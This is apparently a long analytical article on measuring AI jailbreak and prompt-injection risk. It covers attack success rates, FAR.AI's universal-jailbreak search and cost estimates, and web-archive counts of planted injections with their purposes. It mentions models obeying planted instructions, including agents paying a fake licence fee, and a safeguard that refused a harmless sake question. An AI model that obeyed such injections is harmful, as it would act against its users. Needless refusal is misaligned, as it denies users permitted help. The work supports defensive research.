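| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, no extra safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
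| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.8 appears worse than Opus 4.6 in the two coding results without safeguards, but the comparison meets the first of Chouldechova et al.'s conditions only if both tests used equally capable attackers. VentureBeat describes the attacker in the later test as adaptive, meaning that it changed its attacks in response to the model.

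Opus 5's result is for 15 attempts rather than 1, 10 or 100, but the formula puts limits on the success rate at 100. If every target were equally hard, a 98% chance of surviving 15 attempts would mean a 0.98^(100/15) ≈ 87% chance of surviving 100, or an attack success rate of about 13%. The rate would be lower if some targets were harder than others, but it can't be below the 2% rate at 15 attempts. So 100 attempts of the same kind should succeed between 2% and 13% of the time, unless the attacker learns from failures. Opus 4.5's rate at 100 attempts was 63%. The tests may differ, but a gap that large probably reflects real progress.

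OpenAI's figure of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a rate per submitted attack, not per target, and it leaves out the tests that GPT-Red ran before submitting. The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 reports attack rates as high as 92% among rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Those models are now old, and the 92% is a maximum across several models, not a rate for any one budget of attempts. Newer system cards are the place to look for current numbers. The card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on prompt injection.

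A report that no attacks succeeded should also state how many were attempted. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By a standard rule of thumb, zero successes in n independent trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/n. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argued that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed after a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. Even for attackers of the same skill, 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 1,400 more independent attempts.

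## What a count can show when search effort is fixed

Franco's totals for two Claude models were misleading because one model had faced more than four times as many attempts as the other. A count is much more useful when every model is tested with the same candidates, judge and number of attempts. Suppose the child who wants to stay up late picks 100 of the 1,000 sentences from the bedtime template at random and tries them on both parents. If 30 work on one parent and 10 on the other, then roughly 300 of the 1,000 would work on the first parent and 100 on the second. These estimates don't apply to sentences outside the 1,000.

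### How FAR.AI compared four models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran a test of this kind in late June and July 2026. Timm and colleagues built their candidates from the 67 techniques and more than 100 million possible variants described earlier. Of these techniques, 23 are main techniques, which can carry a harmful request on their own. The others change how the request is presented, for example by giving the model a character to play or by encoding the text. A program drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500 by hand. Each set covered the 23 main techniques about evenly.

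The variants then went through up to three stages, separately for each model and each of five subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber).

1. The variant tries 8 harmful requests in the subject and advances if at least 4 work.
2. It tries 24 new requests and advances if at least 12 work.
3. It tries the full set of 72 requests. If at least 54 work, or 75%, it counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and subject.

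The first stage takes little effort and rejects few good candidates. A variant that works on exactly 75% of requests would fail it only about 3% of the time.

Timm et al. also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Repeating a request therefore can't explain the universal jailbreaks, though it might explain some of the older jailbreaks that Chouldechova et al. examined.

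The judge was a language model that scored each answer on whether it gave usable help, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass on all three to count as a success. On 600 answers that people had also labeled, the judge passed 2.3% of those labeled failures and rejected 23.6% of those labeled successes.

False passes hardly matter here, because the judge would have to wrongly pass a useless variant on 54 of 72 requests for it to reach the bar. (In the invented report, false passes from a judge with a similar error rate made up about two thirds of the total.) Misses matter more, because if the judge misses 23.6% of successes, a jailbreak that works on every request will score about 76%, barely above the bar. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so a perfect jailbreak would be expected to score 67% and fail.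 The counts are therefore probably too low, but it's hard to say by how much, because the judge may make fewer mistakes on the complete, detailed answers that a strong jailbreak gets. Ten variants did pass the bar in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

The effort wasn't perfectly equal either. Timm et al. first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting should have made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best results, slightly easier to jailbreak.

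### The order held and the totals did not

The table gives the number of variants that were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject.

| Model | 1,000 random variants | 500 expert-chosen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Allowing for chance, the random search suggests that about 5% to 8% of variants work against Grok 4.5 and about 1% to 3% work against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranges don't overlap, so the count is good evidence that universal jailbreaks from this pool are more common against Grok. If Grok's 6.3% rate held across the whole pool, more than six million variants would work against it, but that total is mostly a result of how many optional techniques the pool allows.

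Both searches put the models in the same order, but Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random search and only 1.7 times as many under expert choice. The ratio had to shrink because the expert chose only 500 variants, and 3.5 times Gemini's 231 is over 800. If one company had published the random result for Grok and another the expert result for Gemini, readers would have compared 63 with 231 and probably concluded that Gemini was more vulnerable.

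Timm et al. also compared average success rates for Grok and Gemini in each of the five subjects. Across these ten combinations, the rank correlation between random and expert search was 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. Timm et al. conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points more effectively and did not find new ones. That seems right for this toolkit, but both searches used the same 67 techniques, which makes agreement more likely, and one person made all the expert choices.

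The ranking of models can change when the attacks differ more. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation, on 15 models. Success rates were more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but lower for all three of Amazon's Nova models. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 points. So a fixed test can rank models reliably for one kind of attack and still give the wrong order for another.

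Fixed tests also help track one developer's progress. Ten of the expert-chosen variants were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5, while the counts in the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose. SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, seems to have fixed something specific to biology.

### What it costs to find one

An attacker usually needs one universal jailbreak, not 63, so Timm et al. estimate what it would cost to find the first. Their attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, tries the random variants one at a time in random order, and stops as soon as one passes. The estimate multiplies four factors:

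cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

- The price per attempt is the average charge for sending one request to the model.
- The attempts per candidate are 8 + s × (103 − 8), where s is the share of candidates that pass a screen of 8 requests. Only those go on to the full 103, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with fairly small chances of error.
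- The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by W, where W adds up every candidate's chance of passing both tests. The formula marks down unreliable candidates, and those that work on half of the requests or fewer count for nothing.
- The redundancy factor is the effective number of successes if their similarity is ignored, divided by the effective number if it is taken into account. It is 1 when the successes have nothing in common and rises as they become more alike.

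Take the version of the invented report in which 30 of 1,000 templates work on every request and the other 970 never get past the screen. If an attempt costs five cents, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.03 × 95 = 10.85 attempts per template and goes through 1,000 / 30 ≈ 33 templates. The cost is about $18 before the redundancy factor is applied.

This is what Timm et al. estimate for the real models, with the redundancy factor included.

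| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | $719 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | $838 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | $925 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | $954 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

(For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every subject.)

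Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini in all four subjects where the search found anything, and Timm et al. got the same order of models with every formula setting they tried. The dollar amounts are much less stable. Screening candidates first cuts the cost of a chemical jailbreak for Grok by a factor of seven. A stricter confirmation test raises all the costs roughly in proportion to the number of attempts it needs. The price per attempt is unrelated to safeguards, so a developer could double the estimated cost of breaking its model by doubling what it charges.

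FAR.AI calculates its headline figures more simply, by dividing the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a figure of $24 for Grok in cyber alone and calls cyber its weakest subject. By the longer formula, cyber costs $206, the most of the four subjects in which anything worked. The statement also says $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information "across every domain we tested". That is wrong if it means a universal jailbreak in each domain, since no variant met the bar for Grok 4.5 in biology.

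When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula would give an infinite number of tries. Timm et al. therefore replace W with 3, using the same rule of thumb that gave 3/n for zero successes in n trials. With 1,000 candidates, the attacker would then need at least 333 tries on average. This is a lower bound only on the average, although Timm et al. describe it as the least an attacker will need. If 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a working one in the first 100 tries.

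The $14,200 bound is also puzzling. By the formula, it should differ between models with different prices, and it should be up to 13 times lower with screening than without. Timm et al. give the same figure in every case, so it is safer to read it as "none found" than as a price. FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varies by more than a hundredfold depends on this bound. The headline figures for the two models that broke differ about fivefold.

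### Does similarity make the first success harder to find?

Timm et al. justify the redundancy factor by comparing hundreds of needles scattered through a haystack with a single, slightly bigger needle. This comparison is wrong for the attacker they describe.

If 1,000 cards are shuffled and 30 of them are marked, the first marked card comes up on average at position 1,001 / 31 ≈ 32. The average is the same whether the marks are all red or in 30 different colours, because colour doesn't affect the order. In the same way, an attacker who goes through 1,000 templates in random order will try about 32 on average before finding one of the 30 that work, even if all 30 are rewordings of one idea. If the 30 were counted as identical, the redundancy factor would be 30, and the formula would predict that the attacker has to try all 1,000.

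Similarity does matter if the attacker finishes one technique before starting the next. Suppose the 1,000 templates are split evenly among ten techniques. If each technique contains three of the 30 working templates, the attacker needs about 25 tries on average. If all 30 belong to one technique, the attacker needs about 450, because an average of 4.5 useless techniques come first.

The two cases also differ after a fix. If the developer blocks one technique, all 30 jailbreaks may disappear in the second case, while 27 remain in the first and random search is hardly slower. The redundancy factor is therefore a reasonable measure of how concentrated a model's weaknesses are, and perhaps of how much a single fix would achieve. Since the factor is never below 1, including it can only raise the estimated cost, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high for an attacker who searches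 at random. The order of Grok and Gemini doesn't depend on the factor, because the simpler headline figures leave it out.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, gave times from ten minutes for one model to seven hours for another. The government statement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The time also varied by subject, with biology taking about five hours and other harms ten minutes. Davies's team has broken every system it has tested.

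The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

A single time to first success depends heavily on chance. If a team has the same chance of success in every minute of work, and two models are equally hard to break, the second will still take at least twice as long as the first in one case out of three. It will take at least 42 times as long, the ratio of seven hours to ten minutes, only about 2% of the time. The 40-fold increase is therefore probably real, but the difference between six hours and seven could easily be due to chance. The figures may understate the improvement in safeguards, since Davies says attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved.

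Expert time is also a better guide than FAR.AI's prices to what an attacker without the toolkit would face, because those prices leave out the work of collecting the techniques, writing the requests and building the judge. In ordinary software, the checking alone can cost more than the search. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) examines an AI search for flaws in the Firefox browser that produced 5.1 reports for every flaw accepted as real. On rough assumptions about prices and wages, the search cost $227 to $909 per accepted flaw, and expert checks of the reports added $255 to $2,545.

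### Why each new flaw costs more than the last

All these measures concern the first success. To estimate how many distinct weaknesses a system has, we need to know how quickly further searching finds new ones. There are good data on this for ordinary software.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated adding machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs, so that doubling the machines doubled the number of inputs tried per minute. With twice the machines, a fuzzer found the same flaws in half the time. But to find more flaws in the same time, the number of machines had to be multiplied again for each additional flaw. For example, if every doubling adds one flaw, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many machines.

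In one of Böhme and Falk's examples, a company has stopped finding new flaws with 25,000 machines. It rents 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker would then need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more.

This pattern may help explain why crash counts predicted bug counts so poorly in Klees et al.'s runs. Nobody seems to have run Böhme and Falk's experiment on jailbreaks. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a company that doubles its testing and finds only one new technique has learned little about whether its model became safer, because that could happen even if the model hadn't changed.

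People slow down less than machines do. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the rate of discovery as falling with time according to a power law:

rate of new discoveries = C × time^(−α).

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) puts α between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers that change inputs at random. α was about 0.4 for participants in a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. After ten times as long, the fuzzers' rate has fallen to 1% or less of its earlier level, while the bounty hunters' rate has fallen only to about 40%. Böhme and Falk's rule corresponds to an α of 1, and one might expect a value between the other two for fuzzers that learn which inputs reach new parts of a program. The comparison is rough because the three figures come from different software. Still, if a fuzzer has found nothing new for a month, that is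 weak evidence that a crowd of people would find nothing either.

### What a zero proves

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among 1,000 random variants. By the 3/n rule, up to about 0.3% of variants drawn this way could still pass its test, which would be 300,000 in a pool of 100 million. The 500 variants that an experienced person chose as best guesses also failed on both models, although they worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5.

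FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that learn from the model's answers, which can succeed where a fixed list fails. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak that gets help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a count of zero. It also reports that an alleged jailbreak in a narrow area of cybersecurity led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. FAR.AI's test might not have counted such a narrow jailbreak even if the search had found it.

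In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a model that anyone can download. The zeros are consistent with his estimate, since they show that the low-effort methods that work on Grok and Gemini don't work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

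A model can also get a zero by refusing too much. Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked all 360 plain harmful requests before the model could answer, but Gleave says they also reacted to a question about how sake is fermented. FAR.AI's count doesn't penalise such mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does, by measuring whether models refuse harmful requests under common attacks and whether they answer harmless ones.

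FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out, but its July results cover none of today's leading models. For some of those, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests for help with chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's results, because an attack that succeeds once may be far from universal.

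## Measuring prevalence by searching the public web

Contests, generators and leaderboards measure what happens when testers attack a model. Measuring how often other people use jailbreaks like the 3,000 in the invented report requires reading users' conversations, which few outsiders can do. Indirect prompt injections are easier to look for, because the attacker has to leave the instruction where a model will read it, and anyone can search the public web.

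### How to search a web archive

Common Crawl, a public archive, publishes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. In April 2026, Google described a three-step search of several snapshots.

1. A program searches every page for phrases that are common in known injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
2. A language model (Google used Gemini) reads the text around each match and judges what its writer intended and whether it fits the rest of the page.
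3. People review the results.

The second and third steps are necessary because most of the raw matches in Google's early searches were harmless text from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Real injections are so rare that a few thousand articles on the subject can outnumber them.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, an article of this kind, describes a dozen real injections, so a phrase search would probably match it. It also opens with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it describes. A reviewer would have to decide whether that note counts as an injection.

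### From 31,206 matches to 15,387 injections

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They collected phrases from research papers and published attacks, then added variants using synonyms, for a total of 3,963. They searched for these phrases in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is the name at the start of a web address, such as news.example.org, and can have one page or millions. They also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines and can find servers that no web page links to.

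Reviewers then decided whether each match worked as an instruction to a model or only described or quoted one. To save time, they judged matches together when the phrase, surrounding text and position on the page were the same.

| Source | Matches | Confirmed injections | Share confirmed | Hosts with confirmed injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% | 285 |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 99% | 1,700 |
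| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% | 155 |
| All three | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49% | 2,042 |

(Some hosts appear in more than one source.)

Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in a header as real, which partly explains the near-perfect results for Censys and Shodan. Headers are lines that a server sends along with a page and that browsers don't display. They contained about three quarters of the confirmed injections from Censys and Shodan, and about half of the whole collection. The rule seems reasonable, since an article about prompt injection would put its examples on the page. But it hides how unreliable phrase matching is outside headers, where only about 30% of the Common Crawl matches were real.

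Common Crawl is also the only one of the three sources that can give a prevalence. The other two searches returned pages that matched, without a count of the pages that didn't. The archive sample gives

9,676 affected pages / 1.2 billion addresses ≈ 8 per million

285 affected hosts / 24.8 million hosts ≈ 11 per million.

Someone who divided all 2,042 hosts by 24.8 million would get 82 per million, about seven times too high.

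### The unit can reverse the ranking

The best unit depends partly on who wrote the injection. Khodayari et al. sorted the Common Crawl cases into three groups.

| Who wrote it | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone with a listing on the site, such as a job advert | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

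A site operator can add the same header to every page by changing one setting, so counting hosts is fairer for injections placed by operators. For injections posted by users, counting pages is better because a single job site may carry adverts from hundreds of unrelated employers. Users account for under 2% of the injections but 28% of the affected hosts.

The choice matters even more when comparing templates. These are four of the most common in the full collection.

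| What the template asks the model to do | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given subject | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to a different site | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Repeat a fixed text without end | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |

The story template accounts for many more injections than the repeated text, but it appears on 2 hosts. The repeated text appears on 1,018 hosts and ranks first overall by that count.

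Even 1,018 hosts may be the work of one person or company. The counts for this template almost exactly match those for a header called X-LLM, which Khodayari et al. found 1,022 times on 1,017 hosts. A hosting company or a piece of software could have added that header to all of them at once. Most of these hosts can't have come from Common Crawl, which had only 285 affected hosts, so they hardly affect the figure of 11 per million. Ideally, we would count separate decisions to plant an injection, but an archive doesn't record those.

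### 363 templates

To find the templates, Khodayari et al. converted the injections to lowercase, removed punctuation, and replaced details such as numbers with placeholders. A program then grouped injections whose sets of meaningful words had an overlap above 0.75.

One common way to calculate overlap is to divide the number of words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "Everyone in my class stays up until nine on Fridays" has five meaningful words: everyone, class, stays, nine and Fridays. If the child changes Fridays to Saturdays, the two sentences share four of six words, an overlap of 0.67, and count as two templates. If the child changes one word in a longer plea with ten meaningful words, the overlap is 9/11 ≈ 0.82, and both versions count as one template. A rule like this tends to separate variants of short texts and group variants of long ones.

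The program reduced the 15,387 injections to 363 templates, of which 54 cover 95% of the collection. If injections with the same template count as identical and all others as unrelated, the effective number of distinct attacks is below 12.

Technique varies even less. In 99% of cases, the injection directly tells the model to drop its current task. Khodayari et al. reasonably conclude that defenders should concentrate on this pattern first. But many of the phrases they searched for were orders to ignore earlier instructions, so the search was bound to find mostly injections of that kind. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about how common injections that use subtler persuasion are.

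### How many templates has the search missed?

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how often further searching will find something new:

chance that the next find is new ≈ number of templates seen once / total number of finds.

In this collection, 144 templates appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next injection found has a new template is 144 / 15,387 ≈ 0.9%. The estimate treats each injection in the collection as if it were the next find. Its template would be new only if no other injection used it, which is true of 144 of the 15,387. About nine of the next 1,000 finds should therefore have a template that the search hasn't seen.

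The estimate assumes that finds are independent, but injections come in clusters. Once the search had found one story request on a host, it was likely to find hundreds more there. Those copies increase the total but provide little information about other hosts.

A rough correction is to count each template once per host. At least 148 templates appear on only one host. Of these, 144 were seen once, and the other four are among the ten most common templates, with hundreds of copies each. If most hosts have only one template, there are about 2,042 finds, and the estimate rises to 148 / 2,042 ≈ 7%. If the 1,018 hosts with the repeated text also count as one source, it rises to about 15%.

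The estimate also applies only to further searches of the same kind. Common Crawl had 283 templates, and Censys and Shodan added another 80. Those two sources had at most 117 templates between them, so more than two thirds of their templates were new. Someone who had searched only Common Crawl and concluded that few templates remained would have been wrong.

### Mostly pranks and protests

Khodayari et al. also worked out what the writers seemed to want.

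| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose AI bots, for example in job applications | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

(One injection can have several purposes. Another 2,632 gave orders with no clear purpose.)

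Many of these people are defending their own sites. An artist who wants to keep work out of AI training data might add an instruction telling models to return random numbers. This fits the definition of an indirect prompt injection, but few readers would think of it when they see a total of 15,387. Data theft accounts for 13 cases, less than 0.1% of the total. Nine were attempts to get the model's hidden instructions, and four were attempts to get secrets such as access keys.

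To test whether models obey the injections, Khodayari et al. picked 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model saw each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and people checked every answer.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's visible structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
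| HTML, the page's underlying code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for three small models reading plain text. Two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, obeyed the injection in 5 of their 800 trials. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it.

Plain text seems riskier because it removes the clues that an instruction was hidden from human readers. Khodayari et al. warn that the low rates for HTML and full responses partly reflect pages that were too long for some models. But this explains little of the difference, since leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still far below the 3.9% for plain text.

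These rates give each distinct wording equal weight, whether it was found once or a thousand times, so they don't give the chance that the attack on a randomly chosen affected page will succeed. The trials also measure exploitability for only one fairly harmless task, writing a summary, in which the model can't make a payment or delete a file.

### Is the number rising?

Google repeated its search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google doesn't give the counts, which matter because a rise from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not, unless a few sites had copied one injection onto hundreds of pages. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

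Many pages also appear in one snapshot after another. When Khodayari et al. looked up older copies of their affected pages, they found that 93% of the available copies already had an injection three months earlier and 66% had one a year earlier. Each monthly total therefore mostly counts old injections again. (This doesn't show whether the total was growing, because pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025 weren't on the list.)

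Google found little sophistication. Most cases looked like individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and the few attempts at data theft made little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. This agrees with Khodayari's 13 cases of data theft, although both searches used the same archive and similar phrases, so they could have missed the same attacks. Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate much of the work.

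Later searches of Common Crawl show no sign of a surge. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined 217 million server responses from the September 2026 snapshot. Of the 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI, almost all just pointed to another resource. Thirty sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Khodayari's sample, more than five times as large, had at most 179 hosts with header injections. The methods differ too much for a close comparison, but a tenfold increase would probably have been visible.

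Two searches looked at llms.txt files, which some sites use to describe themselves to language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files and reports injections in "a few". Signals Corps, the security company where Andrews works, found two injection attempts across 113,457 sites. That is about 18 per million, close to the earlier 11 per million hosts, but with only two cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 64 per million.

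Security companies that search for malicious sites find a more worrying mix. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, reports that 14.2% of the injections in its own data aimed to destroy data and 9.5% tried to get past AI content checks. It gives no total, so we can't tell how many cases these percentages represent. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found injections with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. They also found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. They may be right about the payment scams, but a shared template is weak evidence of organisation because people also copy jokes and protest notices from each other.

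Even a handful of sites can matter if agents are likely to visit them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers had pushed their sites up the search results. One site posed as the documentation for a programming library and carried instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key. In Zscaler's tests, 4 of 26 models made the payment. A programmer's agent is much more likely to open a high-ranking page about the library it needs than a page chosen at random, yet two such sites would barely change a rate measured across millions of pages. The figure of 8 pages per million is therefore a poor guide to how often agents encounter an injection. It could also be too high for everyday browsing, since Khodayari et al. found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites.

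### What a web search misses

A phrase search finds only wording that someone thought to include. Khodayari et al. acknowledge that theirs could miss injections that are disguised, newly phrased or in other languages, and that it can't detect instructions inside images, so they call their figures a lower bound. Estimating how far these figures fall below the true rate is hard. People could check by reading a random sample of pages in full, but at 8 affected pages per million, a sample of 100,000 would contain about one on average. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, they would find only about eight.

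A site can also show AI agents different content from what it shows an archive. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI bot. Classifying visitors isn't itself an attack, but an attacker can use it to show an injection only to agents, and the archived copy won't contain it.

Common Crawl also leaves out sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google notes that people have seen injections on social media and has left them for a separate study. Anyone on these platforms can put text in front of a model without owning a website, so users may account for a much larger share of injections there than the 2% in Khodayari's sample.

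A bigger gap is that searches of the public web miss email and private documents. Google warns, in writing about its Workspace office software, that attackers can plant instructions in any data or tools that a model uses for a task. Someone who wants to rob a particular company has little reason to post the injection on a public page, where researchers might find it and the company's assistant may never see it. An email goes straight to the target and never enters a web archive, so these searches may well be least likely to find the attacks with the most serious aims.

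## Measuring prevalence from incidents, conversations and provider data

Estimates of how often people use jailbreaks have to come from incident reports, collections of conversations, AI companies' own records and decoy systems, because web searches can't provide a count. To interpret any of these estimates, readers need to know what was counted, out of what total, and which cases were more likely to be included.

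### OWASP's vote and its incident records

On 4 August 2026, OWASP published a new list of the ten biggest risks for applications built on language models. It had based earlier editions on the votes of practitioners who attack and defend such applications. ReversingLabs reports that this time the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Programs sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

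Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, and OWASP uses that term broadly enough to include many jailbreaks. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, or confident wrong answers, finished seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that practitioners voted it near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident records.

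Prompt injection's first place also depends on how OWASP combined the two rankings. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Disclosure of sensitive information, which seems to have come second on both lists, would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must have used some other method, perhaps averaging scores instead of ranks.

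The incident data shows how recorded incidents divide among types of risk, but it has no denominator, because it doesn't count the applications that were running or the attacks they faced. Vulnerability databases also list flaws that researchers reported before anyone attacked them, so some of the recorded incidents may have had no victims. An injection is often the cause of a leak, so if the programs gave each incident only one category, they may have counted many injections as disclosure.

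OWASP has a different explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." That could be right, but the same count could arise in other ways, because

public incidents = attempts × success rate × share of successes that become public.

These three invented situations all produce ten public incidents.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Share made public |
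|---|---|---|---|
| Many attacks, strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Few attacks, weak defences | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Many successes that victims don't notice | 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

OWASP gives the explanation in the first row. The third is also plausible, since a successful injection can leave the user with a summary that looks normal. In that case, the low count would reflect successful attacks that went unnoticed rather than defences that work.

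To find out which row is closest, companies would have to record how many attempts, including blocked ones, occur per million emails or pages their models read, and check a random sample of what got through. If OWASP is right, well-defended and poorly defended applications should face attempts at similar rates, and most of the successes should come from the poorly defended ones. Without such data, no incident count could move injection down the list, because supporters of the argument could take a high count as evidence that injection is dangerous and a low one as evidence that teams are working hard to prevent it.

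Practitioners' votes are also biased, because people who work on injection all day may overrate it. They may still be right about its importance, but the vote measures their concern rather than how often attacks happen.

### Conversations that researchers can read

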